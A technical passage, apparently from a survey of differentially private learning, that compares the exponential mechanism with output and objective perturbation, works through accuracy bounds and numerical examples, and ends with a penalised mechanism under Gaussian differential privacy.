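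The contaminated-shop class has Littlestone dimension 1, because a learner can predict that everyone is healthy until it makes a mistake, and that mistake identifies the shop. For thresholds on d-bit numbers, an adversary can force d mistakes by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. On a continuous scale it can force mistakes forever, so continuous thresholds are not learnable even under approximate privacy.

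On a finite scale, however, approximate privacy helps a great deal. Yan showed that for classes of VC dimension 1, which include thresholds, the number of records needed grows only with log* d, where d is the Littlestone dimension. log* d is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm to get from d to 1 or below. For 32-bit thresholds, log* d is 4.

### The structural exponential mechanism

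Moran and Yan's mechanism, which they applied to subspaces in the earlier example, works for any class with finite Littlestone dimension. Its inputs are a score q with sensitivity Δ, a whole-number rank ρ(h) fixed in advance for every possible output, and a finite candidate set built from the data. It draws a candidate h with probability proportional to

exp((ε/(2Δ))·(q(h) + λρ(h))),  where λ = Δ + (2Δ/ε)·ln(8B/δ).

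As with subspaces, each candidate that disappears must have a higher-ranked partner that stays on the list. Here the two scores must also be within Δ of each other. The constant B limits how many candidates can disappear at once, since at most Bᵗ of them may lie t ranks below the same partner.

The bonus gives a candidate t ranks below its partner at most (δ/(8B))ᵗ of the partner's weight. Multiplying by Bᵗ and summing over all t ≥ 1 gives at most δ/(8 − δ). The disappearing candidates' combined weight is therefore at most this fraction of the other dataset's total. The two totals differ by less than a factor of 2, so the probability of drawing a disappearing candidate is below δ/2. The usual proof covers the candidates on both lists, and the rest of δ accounts for the small extra change in the normalising constant.

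No finite bonus can achieve this with δ = 0, because under pure privacy no candidate can be on only one of the two lists. As δ approaches zero, λ grows without limit, and in the limit the mechanism always draws a candidate of the highest rank, however badly it fits.

For a Littlestone class, the rank measures how much of the class's dimension remains after fixing a classifier's labels on a few points. In the shop example, the candidates of rank 0 are the classifiers that each mark one shop in the data as at fault. The only other candidate marks no shop as at fault and has rank 1. It is not in the class, but on any two shops it agrees with some classifier that is.

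With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, λ is about 37, so blaming no shop gets a bonus equal to 37 correctly classified customers. If the contaminated shop made 60 customers ill, the mechanism is about 100,000 times as likely to blame it as to blame no shop. If it made 30 ill, blaming no shop is about 32 times as likely as blaming that shop. Approximate privacy thus lets a learner name one shop out of infinitely many if there are enough cases.

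If the score counts correct classifications, the bonus has the same effect as adding the penalty λ(d − ρ(h))/n to the error rate. In the shop example, where n = 10,000, the penalty is 0.0037 per rank. Like Wang and colleagues' penalty, it shrinks to zero as n grows.

With probability at least 1 − β, the released candidate's score is below the best one by at most

(2Δ/ε)·(R·ln(16B/δ) + ln(N/β)),

where N is the number of candidates and R is the difference between their highest and lowest ranks. For a class of Littlestone dimension d, R is at most d, B is 4(d + 1), and ln N is of order d·ln n. If some classifier in the class is always right, the number of records needed for error α is of order

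(d·ln(d/(αεδ)) + ln(1/β))/(αε).

For d = 10, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and 95% confidence, the explicit bound allows about 635 mistakes (6%) on 10,000 records and about 680 (0.7%) on 100,000. The guarantee does not limit computing time, and building the candidate set can be very slow.

Lyu (2025), in *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited*, had also sampled from candidates that depend strongly on the data, but needed about d⁵ records. The general bound can be improved further only by constant factors. Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026), in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*, constructed classes of VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension L for which every learner with ε = 1 and δ = n^(−1.1) needs on the order of L·log L records. This refuted the conjecture that Yan's result for VC dimension 1 extends to all classes of small VC dimension.

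The proof applies the packing idea to a few records at a time. The data come from a hidden sequence of m = L − 2 nested sets, with about n/(2m) records from each. If the records from one set are withheld, (m + 1)⁴ sets could fill the gap, so an algorithm can only guess. Each restored record raises its chance of guessing right by at most a factor of e, plus some slack from δ, which stays small because each group of records is small. So each set needs on the order of log m records, and all m sets together need on the order of m log m.

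### Does the recipe learn everything that privacy allows?

Wang and colleagues left open whether their algorithm learns every privately learnable problem, including problems other than classification. No later paper seems to have answered this, but the answer depends on the base measure.

When the mechanism samples with respect to ordinary volume, the recipe fails on some privately learnable problems. One example is a case of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' trivial exception, in which every threshold on [0, 1] has a loss of at least 1/2 on every record and one extra model always has a loss of 0. The extra model has zero volume, so the mechanism never draws it, whatever the penalty.

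If the owner may choose any base measure, the answer is yes. By the subsampling argument behind Theorem 7, a privately learnable problem has a private algorithm A whose privacy level εₙ and excess empirical risk both go to zero. Let the base measure be the distribution of A's output on n dummy records. By group privacy, A's output distribution on the real data has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most nεₙ from this base measure. Now run the exponential mechanism with a privacy level of √εₙ. By the free-energy property, its expected empirical risk exceeds that of A by at most

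(2/(n√εₙ)) · nεₙ = 2√εₙ.

This also goes to zero, so by Corollary 9 the mechanism learns the problem. The construction requires a working private learner, so it doesn't help find one. It also converges slowly. If the original learner has ε = 1 and there are a million records, εₙ is 0.0047, and the mechanism runs at a privacy level of 0.069 and adds at most 0.14 to the excess empirical risk.

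## How it compares with adding Laplace noise

With the score −|r − q(Z)|, the exponential mechanism releases q(Z) plus Laplace noise of scale 2Δ/ε, twice the scale Δ/ε that the Laplace mechanism needs. For the average of 1,000 values in [0, 1] at ε = 1, this noise exceeds 0.003 in absolute value about 22% of the time, compared with 5% for the Laplace mechanism.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary here because the normalising constant is the same for every dataset, but that holds only if r can be any real number. Suppose the owner keeps the narrower noise and draws r only from [0, 1]. If all 1,000 values are 0, the interval cuts off half of the Laplace curve and the constant is 0.001. If one value is 1 instead, the average is 0.001, the interval cuts off less of the curve and the constant is 0.00163. The density at r = 0 therefore differs between these neighbouring datasets by a factor of e ×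 1.63 = 4.4, so the draw is only 1.49-private. The owner can keep ε at 1 by adding the noise first and then moving any result outside [0, 1] to the nearer end, because the second step is post-processing.

### Noise on the scores

On a finite list of models, the exponential mechanism is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each model's score −F(h, Z) and keeping the model with the highest result. Each noise value is −ln(−ln U) divided by k, where U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

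The variable E = −ln U is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The noisy score is −F(h, Z) − (1/k)·ln E, so the model with the highest noisy score is the one with the smallest value of E·exp(kF(h, Z)). This product is exponentially distributed with rate exp(−kF(h, Z)). Among independent exponential variables, the probability that a given one is the smallest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. This is the probability that the exponential mechanism assigns to the model.

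In the hospital example, k is 100, so the noise on each model's error has a scale of 0.01. The best two models have errors of 0.10 and 0.12, and the first is chosen 88% of the time. The noise also explains the logarithm in the accuracy bound. The largest of M Gumbel draws is typically about ln M times the noise scale, so among a million bad models, the largest reduction in error due to noise is typically about 13.8 times that scale. With 10,000 records and ε = 1, that is 0.0028, the bound on the expected excess found earlier.

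An owner could instead publish every model's risk with Laplace noise and let readers pick the best. One record can change each of the M risks by up to 1/n, so under composition each risk gets a privacy level of ε/M and needs noise of scale M/(nε). With ε = 1, three models and 200 patients, the scale is 0.015 and the first model comes out best about 78% of the time, so the hospital can publish all three errors with a modest loss of accuracy. With a million models and 10,000 records, the scale is 100, which is far larger than the errors, since they lie between 0 and 1.

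The extra noise is needed to publish the scores and has little to do with the shape of the Laplace distribution. Suppose the owner adds Laplace noise of scale 2/(nε) to each risk and publishes only the name of the model with the lowest noisy risk. If the noise on the other models is held fixed, model j wins when its own noise falls below some threshold, and replacing one record moves that threshold by at most 2/n. Its probability of winning therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, however many models there are. In the hospital example, the first model wins 86% of the time under this rule, almost as often as with Gumbel noise.

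### Noise on the answer

Adding noise directly to the fitted model works badly when changing one record can move the model a long way. Suppose the data are 1,001 numbers in [0, 1] and the loss is |h − z|, so the best h is the median. If 501 of the numbers are 0 and 500 are 1, the median is 0, and changing a single 0 to a 1 moves it to 1. Yet the average loss on the original data barely depends on h, rising only from 0.4995 at h = 0 to 0.5005 at h = 1. The median has sensitivity 1, the full width of the range, for any odd number of records, so at ε = 1 the Laplace mechanism must add noise of scale 1.

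On this dataset the noise does little harm, because every h in [0, 1] has a loss within 0.001 of the best. But the Laplace mechanism must use the same noise scale on every dataset. Suppose all 1,001 records are 0.3. Replacing one record cannot change the median, yet the mechanism still adds noise of scale 1. Even after clamping its output to [0, 1], its expected excess risk is 0.38.

The exponential mechanism scores each h by its loss, with k about 500. When all records are 0.3, its expected excess risk is about 0.002. On the nearly tied dataset, its density falls by only 39% between h = 0 and h = 1, so it can return almost any number in the range. The excess risk is still at most 0.001, because all these numbers fit about equally well.

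### Making the minimiser stable

A ridge penalty stops the jump. Suppose that the loss is convex and L-Lipschitz and the penalty is (λ/2)‖h‖². Let h and h′ minimise F for neighbouring datasets Z and Z′, and let r be the distance between them. Strong convexity means that moving a distance r from a minimum raises F by at least λr²/2, so

F(h′, Z) − F(h, Z) ≥ λr²/2  and  F(h, Z′) − F(h′, Z′) ≥ λr²/2.

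Now add the two inequalities. The penalty and all the shared records cancel, which leaves only the losses on the replaced record and its replacement. Each of these changes by at most Lr between h and h′, and each has a weight of 1/n. Hence λr² ≤ 2Lr/n, and

‖h − h′‖ ≤ 2L/(nλ).

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved this bound for differentiable losses. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues removed the need for differentiability in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015), but they used only one of the two inequalities, so their bound is twice as large.

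In the median example with λ = 0.1, replacing one record moves the penalised minimiser from 0 to 0.01 instead of from 0 to 1, which is within the bound of 0.02. But the penalty introduces a bias. If 52.5% of the records were 1 and the rest 0, the median would be 1 but the penalised minimiser would be 0.5, which raises the loss by 0.025.

### Output perturbation

Once the minimiser is stable, the owner can add noise to it. Chaudhuri and colleagues call this output perturbation:

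1. Compute the minimiser ĥ of F.
2. Draw a noise vector b with density proportional to exp(−(nλε/(2L))·‖b‖). Its direction is uniformly random, and its length follows a gamma distribution with an average of 2Ld/(nλε).
3. Release ĥ + b.

The privacy proof is the same as for the Laplace mechanism, but with distances between vectors instead of numbers. Replacing one record moves ĥ by at most 2L/(nλ), so the density at any output changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Output perturbation is also a kind of exponential mechanism, whose score is minus the distance from the minimiser. The recipe of Wang and colleagues uses minus the penalised risk instead. A model far from the minimiser may fit almost as well, and only the risk-based score reflects this.

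The noise also has the same size in every direction, regardless of the data. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (2024) tested the method on synthetic data with normally distributed noise and found that it shifts the whole error curve of ordinary regression up by the noise variance.

### Objective perturbation

Chaudhuri and colleagues also developed a method that adds the noise before the minimisation. They assume a linear model, records whose feature vectors have length at most 1, and a loss with a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative of at most c. For logistic regression, c is 1/4. The method has three steps:

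1. Set ε′ = ε − 2·ln(1 + c/(nλ)).
2. Draw a vector b with density proportional to exp(−(ε′/2)·‖b‖).
3. Release the exact minimiser of F(h, Z) + (1/n)·b·h.

The added term tilts the objective in a random direction. The privacy proof starts from a released model h. The gradient of the tilted objective is zero at h, so only one noise vector b could have produced h, namely −(nλh + the sum of the records' loss gradients at h). Replacing one record moves this b by a distance of at most 2, which changes its density by a factor of at most e^ε′.

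A second factor arises because the map from b to h stretches volumes by an amount that depends on the curvature of the loss. Replacing one record changes the stretch by a factor of at most (1 + c/(nλ))². Step 1 subtracts exactly enough from ε to cover this change, leaving ε′. If λ is so small that ε′ would not be positive, the algorithm increases the quadratic penalty and sets ε′ = ε/2.

The noise in output perturbation grows as λ shrinks, but the tilt does not. In the worst case, the tilt still moves the minimiser by ‖b‖/(nλ), about as far as output noise would. The minimiser moves less if the data also curve the objective. For example, if λ is 0.003 and the loss adds a curvature of 0.05 in every direction, the tilt moves the minimiser about 1/18 as far as in the worst case. Chaudhuri and colleagues' bound on the excess penalised risk is larger for output perturbation by a factor of (c +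 λ)/(2λ), which is about 42 for logistic regression at this λ.

The method needs a smooth loss. The median, for example, uses the loss |h − z|, which has a corner at every record z, and a tilted minimiser often sits on a corner. The algorithm would then publish that person's value exactly, and the same output would have probability zero if their record were replaced.

Corners in the penalty don't cause this problem, because the penalty is the same for both datasets. Kifer, Smith and Thakurta, in *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression* (2012), extended objective perturbation to penalties with corners and to models confined to a convex region. They approximate the penalty with a sequence of smooth ones, and the region with increasingly steep penalties for leaving it. They prove that if every algorithm in a sequence is private at a given level, and the outputs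 converge for every dataset and every value of the noise, then the limit is private at that level too.

With the absolute-value penalty, the limit sets some coefficients to exactly zero with positive probability, which none of the smooth algorithms that approach it does.

Neither kind of noise works well when there are far more features than records. For that case Kifer and colleagues use two steps, as Wang and colleagues' algorithm for sparse models does. Unlike that algorithm, theirs scores each set of s features by the loss of its best model, then fits the coefficients by objective perturbation. Under standard assumptions on the data, the first step finds the right features if n grows faster than s³·ln d.

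### What the experiments found

Chaudhuri and colleagues compared the two methods on two public datasets. One held census records for 45,220 people, and the task was to predict from 105 features whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other was a sample of 70,000 network connections with 119 features, used to detect attacks. They fitted logistic regression and a smoothed support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that favours a wide margin between the two classes, and averaged test errors over ten splits of the data and 50 draws of the noise. The table gives the errors at ε = 0.1, using the best of eight penalty weights for each method.

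| Task and model | Always predicting the common class | No privacy | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic | 25% | 15.3% | 24.0% | 21.6% |
| Income, SVM | 25% | 15.2% | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| Attacks, logistic | 19% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Attacks, SVM | 19% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Objective perturbation did better than output perturbation every time. On the income data, though, output perturbation barely beat a constant guess, and objective perturbation closed less than half of the gap to the ordinary model. The comparison makes both private methods look better than they are, because the best weight was chosen by its test error, and the ε = 0.1 guarantee does not cover that use of the data.

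The penalty has to be much stronger with privacy than without it. Ordinary logistic regression on the income data did best at λ = 10⁻⁷, where output perturbation had an error of 53%, worse than random guessing. Output perturbation did best at λ = 10⁻². Objective perturbation had the same 82% error at λ = 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. At those weights the algorithm adds enough penalty to reach a fixed total, so the owner's choice of λ makes no difference.

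Wu and colleagues predicted warfarin doses for about 3,000 patients from 14 features and found that output perturbation did much better than the functional mechanism. The functional mechanism writes the loss as a polynomial in h and adds noise to the coefficients. Fredrikson and colleagues had used it on the same data and found its accuracy unacceptable even at ε = 5.

Output perturbation came close to ordinary regression at ε = 0.1 when Wu and colleagues set λ to about √(d/(nε)), which does not depend on the records. At ε = 0.2, output perturbation with λ tuned on the data had a mean squared error of 1.82, compared with 22.57 for the functional mechanism. The formula did nearly as well as tuning, and objective perturbation was no better than either. The results suggest that earlier private regressions failed partly because of a poor choice of method.

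Greater accuracy also made the model more vulnerable to the attack at the centre of the warfarin dispute, which guesses a patient's genetic marker. The attack succeeded 45% of the time against the more accurate model and 35% of the time against the noisier one, although both satisfied the same ε for the noise.

### Convex losses: the cost of noise

For a convex, L-Lipschitz loss on a region of diameter D, the excess empirical risk of output perturbation has two parts. The noise moves the model by 2Ld/(nλε) on average, which costs at most L times that distance. If the noise carries the model out of the region, projecting it back brings it no further from the minimiser. The penalty adds a bias of at most λD²/2. The sum,

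2L²d/(nλε) + λD²/2,

is smallest at λ = (2L/D)·√(d/(nε)), where it equals 2LD·√(d/(nε)). Wu and colleagues' formula for λ has the same form.

The exponential mechanism needs no penalty here, and its expected excess is at most 4LDd/(nε) by the d/k bound. With L = D = 1, d = 10, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, the bound is 0.063 for output perturbation and 0.004 for the exponential mechanism, or 0.002 with the sharper sensitivity. Output perturbation would need 2.5 million records to reach a bound of 0.004. For the clinic, the bound is 2.8 km for output perturbation and at most 80 metres for the exponential mechanism.

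The gap appears in the actual error as well as in the proved bounds. Suppose all 10,000 records are the same point in ten dimensions and the loss is the distance to it. The penalty then causes no bias, because the loss pulls harder towards the point than the penalty pulls away. At λ = 0.063, output perturbation has an expected excess of 0.032, all of it from the noise, while the exponential mechanism, with k = 5,000, has 0.002. Output perturbation does worse because its noise has to hide how far the minimiser might move on a less clear-cut dataset, as it did for the median.

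Objective perturbation closes the gap if the loss is smooth. The excess penalised risk is at most ‖b‖²/(n²λ), and the bias is at most λD²/2 if the best model has length at most D. With L = 1, the average of ‖b‖² is 4d(d + 1)/ε′². For logistic regression with the same d, n and ε, the best λ and the bound on the total are both about 0.003, so the bound is about the same as for the exponential mechanism. Kifer and colleagues give the rate as LDd·ln d/(nε), with D replaced by the length of the best model.

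Losses with corners, such as the median's and the hinge loss, remain a problem. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggested rounding off the corners before tilting the objective, but Bassily and colleagues proved that this does not reach the optimal rate. The strongest argument for the exponential mechanism is that it attains this rate for any convex Lipschitz loss, including those with corners.

### Strongly convex losses: where noise wins

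The comparison reverses when the loss is strongly convex and smooth. The slope of the risk is zero at its minimum, so moving a short distance r from there raises the risk only in proportion to r². The Laplace noise has length of order Ld/(nλε). If λ is a fixed property of the loss instead of a penalty that must shrink with n, the excess risk is of order (d/(nε))².

For example, suppose the records are points in a ball of diameter 1 in d = 10 dimensions, and the loss is ½‖h − z‖², so the minimiser is the average record. With n = 10,000 records, replacing one moves the average by at most 1/10,000. At ε = 1, output perturbation adds noise of average length 0.001, and its expected excess risk is d(d + 1)/(2n²ε²), or about 0.0000006.

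The exponential mechanism's density here is normal, centred on the average, with variance 1/k in each direction. The difference between two records' losses is linear in h and varies by at most 1 over the ball, so k can be as large as nε = 10,000. If the average is well inside the ball, the typical error has length 0.03 and the expected excess is d/(2k) = 0.0005, about 900 times larger than with output perturbation.

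The exponential mechanism loses because k must protect against changes in the loss over the whole ball, although nearly all the draws land in a small part of it. Bassily and colleagues fix this with a method they call localisation:

1. Spend half of ε on output perturbation, which gives a rough private estimate of the minimiser.
2. Draw a ball around the estimate that is large enough to contain the true minimiser with near certainty. Its radius is of order Ld·ln n/(nλε).
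3. Spend the other half of ε on the exponential mechanism, sampling only from the part of the region inside this ball.

The ball depends only on a private output, so choosing it uses no additional privacy budget, and the two halves of the budget add up to ε under composition. The smaller diameter allows a larger k, which reduces the expected excess risk from order LDd/(nε) to order L²d²·ln n/(λn²ε²). This matches the lower bound up to the ln n factor when λ, L and D are constants.

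In the averaging example, the noise in the first step has scale 0.0002, and a ball of radius 0.0064 fails to contain the average only about twice in a million runs. With the remaining half of the privacy budget, k can rise from 10,000 to about 390,000, which lowers the d/k bound from 0.001 to 0.00003. Plain noise on the average is still better here, because the loss is smooth. Localisation matters most for strongly convex losses with corners, such as a hinge loss with a fixed ridge penalty. For these, noise on the minimiser raises the loss in proportion to r rather than r², and the excess loss is of order d/(nε).

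### Output perturbation in phases

For risk on new data, Wu and colleagues showed that one round of output perturbation matches the bound that Bassily and colleagues had proved, which is of order √(d/(nε)) for general convex losses. The exponential mechanism's advantage on the dataset did not carry over to that bound, because Bassily and colleagues used an argument that weakened the guarantee to roughly its square root when passing from the dataset to the population. Wu and colleagues left the exponential mechanism out of their experiments because the running time of its sampler grew as n³.

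Later work repeats output perturbation in phases. *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, from April 2026, uses it for losses whose slope has no useful upper limit. The slope of the squared error, for instance, grows with the size of the features. The algorithm replaces each record's loss by a version whose slope is at most C:

l_C(h, z) = min over y in the region of [l(y, z) + C·‖h − y‖].

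A small C keeps the noise low but distorts the loss of extreme records, and the distortion grows with the diameter of the region. The algorithm therefore fits a ridge-penalised model to the modified losses, adds noise to the minimiser, and draws a ball around the noisy minimiser. This ball probably contains the minimiser for the original losses. The algorithm then repeats these steps inside the ball with a new value of C.

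The ball shrinks quickly towards a final radius R*, which depends on the noise. If we assume a bound on the average squared slope, each round reduces the ratio of the current radius to R* to roughly its cube root. Ignoring constants, a ratio of 1,000 falls to 10, then 2.2, then 1.3. Each round uses a share of ε, and the shares total at most ε.

An outer loop turns the fitted models into a guarantee on new data. It splits the records into batches, each half the size of the one before, and uses each batch to fit models close to the previous batch's answer. The ridge penalty pulls towards that answer and becomes 32 times stronger with every batch. If the slope has a bounded q-th moment, the excess population risk is, up to logarithms, of order

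D·[G_q·(d/(nε))^(1 − 1/q) + G₂/√n],

where G_q is a bound on the slope's q-th moment, scaled to the units of a slope. As q grows, the privacy term approaches the rate d/(nε) for losses with bounded slopes. With 10 coefficients, 10,000 records and ε = 1, that term is then of order 0.001, and the sampling error is of order 0.01. The single round of output perturbation had a bound of 0.063. The algorithm runs in polynomial time with high probability and never has to sample from exp(−kF).

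### What each method needs

The methods place different requirements on the solver as well as on the loss. The proof for output perturbation assumes an exact minimiser, but a solver always stops a little short. If its answer is within a distance τ of the true minimiser, the sensitivity rises by at most 2τ, and slightly more noise compensates. At n = 10,000 and λ = 0.063, a solver that gets within 10⁻¹⁰ of the minimum value of F adds about 4% to the noise. The privacy proof for objective perturbation does not allow for this error, because it recovers b from the condition that the slope is exactly zero.

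The exponential mechanism requires drawing from a density over models instead of finding a minimiser, and its privacy does not depend on convexity. An inexact draw weakens its guarantee, just as an inexact minimiser weakens the guarantees of the other methods.

| Method | Loss and penalty | Differentiable loss | Minimiser | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation | Convex, Lipschitz loss; strongly convex F | Not needed | Exact, or with a known error | One noise vector |
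| Objective perturbation | Convex, Lipschitz loss of a linear model; strongly convex F, if necessary after adding a quadratic | Twice, apart from isolated kinks in the slope, with a bounded second derivative | Exact | One noise vector |
| Exponential mechanism | Any loss with bounded sensitivity; finite normalising constant | Not needed | Not needed | Sampler for exp(−kF) |
| Exponential mechanism with localisation | Convex, Lipschitz loss; strongly convex F | Not needed | Exact, or with a known error | One noise vector, then the sampler |

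## A quadratic penalty that improves the privacy guarantee

Noisy gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the empirical risk and adds normal noise to each step. For convex losses under approximate privacy, its excess empirical risk is of order GD√(d·log(1/δ))/(nε), which is essentially the best possible rate. The exponential mechanism with its usual k has an excess of order GDd/(nε), which is about 100 times larger for a model with 10,000 coefficients, ignoring the logarithm.

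Sivakanth Gopi, Yin Tat Lee and Daogao Liu closed this gap in *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism*. They added the penalty (λ/2)‖h‖² to the risk and used a much larger k than the sensitivity allows. The penalty cancels in the pure-privacy proof, but their proof needs it to make the larger k private, so the guarantee depends on λ. The guarantee also fails if F is not convex.

### Telling two normal distributions apart

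Their guarantee uses a different privacy measure. Suppose an attacker knows that the dataset is either Z or its neighbour Z′ and guesses which from the released model. The attacker can pick Z′ when the truth is Z, a false alarm, or pick Z when the truth is Z′, a miss. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, compare this guess with a simpler one: deciding whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if, for all neighbours, the attacker's task is at least as hard as that. In symbols, an attacker with a false-alarm rate of α has a miss rate of at least

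Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

An attacker who accepts a 5% false alarm rate can detect the replaced record at most 13% of the time at μ = 0.5, 26% at μ = 1 and 91% at μ = 3. Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private.

The simplest algorithm of this kind is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normal noise with standard deviation Δ/μ to a quantity of sensitivity Δ. Over repeated releases, the squares of the μ values add up, so three releases at μ/√3 each have a combined privacy parameter of μ.

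A μ-Gaussian guarantee is equivalent to a whole family of approximate-privacy guarantees, one for every ε ≥ 0, with

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε·Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At μ = 0.5, this gives δ = 0.0068 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.0000094 for ε = 2. With 10,000 records, the first δ is far above 1/n, too large to give meaningful protection, and the second is about a tenth of 1/n. So μ = 0.5 corresponds roughly to ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻⁵. It does not imply pure privacy at any ε, because the ratio of two normal densities is unbounded.

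### Strong convexity hides a small tilt

Gopi and colleagues proved that if V and V′ are both λ-strongly convex on a convex region, and their difference V′ − V is G-Lipschitz, then the distributions with densities proportional to exp(−V) and exp(−V′) on that region are at least as hard to tell apart as two unit-variance normal distributions with means G/√λ apart. This bound does not depend on the number of coefficients.

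For the exponential mechanism, the exponents are kF(h, Z) and kF(h, Z′). If F is λ-strongly convex, both exponents are kλ-strongly convex. They differ only in one record's loss, so the slope of their difference is at most kG/n. The distance between the two normal means is therefore

μ = (kG/n)/√(kλ) = G√k/(n√λ),

and solving for k gives

k = μ²λn²/G².

For a fixed λ, this k grows with n², while the usual k grows in proportion to n. Strong convexity keeps nearly all draws close to the minimum, where changing one record changes the risk only slightly, so k no longer has to be set for the largest change anywhere in the region.

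The proof first reduces the problem to one dimension. Let P and Q be the distributions with densities proportional to e^(−V) and e^(−V′), and let a(h) = V′(h) − V(h). The density of Q is then proportional to e^(−a) times that of P. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for distinguishing P from Q depends only on the ratio of their densities, which is determined by the number a(h).

The next step uses an isoperimetric inequality to limit how widely a(h) can vary. If a set of models has probability z under P, then the set of all models within distance r of it has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + r√λ), with equality for a half-space under a normal distribution with variance 1/λ. We apply this to the set of models where a(h) is below its z-quantile. Since a has slope at most G, a(h) can exceed that quantile by t only at models at least t/G away from the set. The probability of this is at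 most Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − z) − t√λ/G), so a(h) has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation G/√λ.

The last step bounds the attacker's miss rate, the probability under Q that a(h) lies above the threshold. This probability is a ratio of averages of e^(−a) under P. The normal tail bounds on both sides of the threshold show that the ratio is at least the miss rate for two normal distributions G/√λ apart.

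Normal distributions show that the theorem cannot be improved. If V = ½‖h‖² and V′ = ½‖h − b‖² for a fixed vector b, the two densities are normal with means ‖b‖ apart. Both exponents are 1-strongly convex and their difference is linear with slope ‖b‖, so the theorem gives the exact distance.

*Differential Privacy without Sensitivity* (Minami, Arai and colleagues, 2016) had already proved approximate privacy for convex Lipschitz losses with unbounded sensitivity. Its analysis applies to distributions that satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, another condition that limits how widely Lipschitz functions can vary. Gopi and colleagues point out that strongly log-concave distributions satisfy this inequality, but that the resulting bound is looser than their own because it does not use all of the strong convexity.

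### Where added noise no longer wins

In the previous section, the exponential mechanism did much worse than output perturbation at averaging 10,000 points in a ten-dimensional ball of diameter 1. The loss ½‖h − z‖² is 1-strongly convex and G is 1, so no penalty is needed and k = μ²n². If the draw can be any vector, it is normally distributed around the average record with standard deviation 1/(μn) in each direction. The exponential mechanism is then exactly the Gaussian mechanism for an average with sensitivity 1/n.

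At μ = 0.5, k is 25 million and the expected excess risk is d/(2k), or 0.0000002, compared with 0.0005 for the usual k at ε = 1. The difference between the two privacy levels is much too small to explain this factor of 2,500.

For a general strongly convex loss, the excess is at most d/k = G²d/(μ²λn²). Bassily and colleagues' localisation method narrows the region with output perturbation before sampling. It gives pure privacy, but its rate grows with d² instead of d.

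### The recipe for convex losses

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the penalty supplies the missing curvature. Suppose the allowed models form a convex region of diameter D that contains zero. The recipe is then:

1. Choose a privacy level μ, and find a bound G on the slope of the difference between any two records' losses.
2. Choose a penalty weight λ without looking at the data.
3. Set k = μ²λn²/G² and draw a model with density proportional to exp(−k(R̂(h, Z) + (λ/2)‖h‖²)).

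The mechanism's randomness adds at most d/k to the penalised risk, and the penalty adds a bias of at most λD²/2. The expected excess empirical risk is therefore at most

dG²/(μ²λn²) + λD²/2.

A stronger penalty allows a larger k, which reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest at λ = G√(2d)/(μnD), where the two terms are equal and add up to

GD√(2d)/(μn).

With G = D = 1, d = 100, n = 10,000 and μ = 0.5, λ and the bound are both 0.0028, and k is about 71,000. Under approximate privacy with ε and δ below 0.1, the bound is 2GD√(d·log(1/δ))/(nε), which matches the rate of noisy gradient descent.

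The usual bound, GDd/(nε), can be compared with this one only after converting the ε of pure privacy to μ. Setting ε = 0.5 gives 0.02, but for a different level of protection. When k = nε/(GD), the ratio of the densities under Z and Z′ stays within an interval whose ends differ by a factor of e^ε, so the odds of any set of outputs can change by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.8, an event with probability 40% under one dataset can therefore have a probability of at most about 60% under the other. The limit is the same for two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0.5 apart, and at other starting probabilities the mechanism's limit is lower than theirs. So the usual mechanism at ε = 0.8 is also 0.5-Gaussian private.

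The table compares the two bounds on expected excess empirical risk at μ = 0.5, with G = D = 1 and 10,000 records.

| Coefficients | Usual k, at ε = 0.8 | Quadratic penalty, larger k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00025 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.0013 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.0028 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.0089 |

With five coefficients or fewer, the usual calibration has the smaller bound, and its guarantee is stronger because it is pure. The clinic example has only two coefficients, so it gains nothing from the penalty. In high dimensions, the penalty helps a great deal.

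The LORIS example falls in between. With the same scaling and ball of radius 5 as before, G is at most 2 and the penalty is at most 25λ/2, so the best bound is 2·5·√44/(0.5·964) ≈ 0.14. The usual calibration gives a bound of 0.57 at the same μ, not far below the 0.69 loss from always predicting 50%.

The region can be unbounded here, unlike under pure privacy, because this calibration requires a bound only on the slope of the loss difference. For logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1, G is at most 2 over the whole space. The bias is then at most λ/2 times the squared length of the best-fitting model, and this squared length replaces D² in the formulas.

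Lowy and Liu later applied the recipe to bilevel optimisation, which lowered their rate from d/(nε) to √(d·log(1/δ))/(nε), where d is again the number of outer parameters. In this setting, G also has to cover a record's effect on the solution of the inner problem. According to the 2024 journal version of *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism*, later work extended the approach to other ways of measuring distance between models, using a penalty that is strongly convex in the chosen distance.

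### Privacy from an ordinary prior

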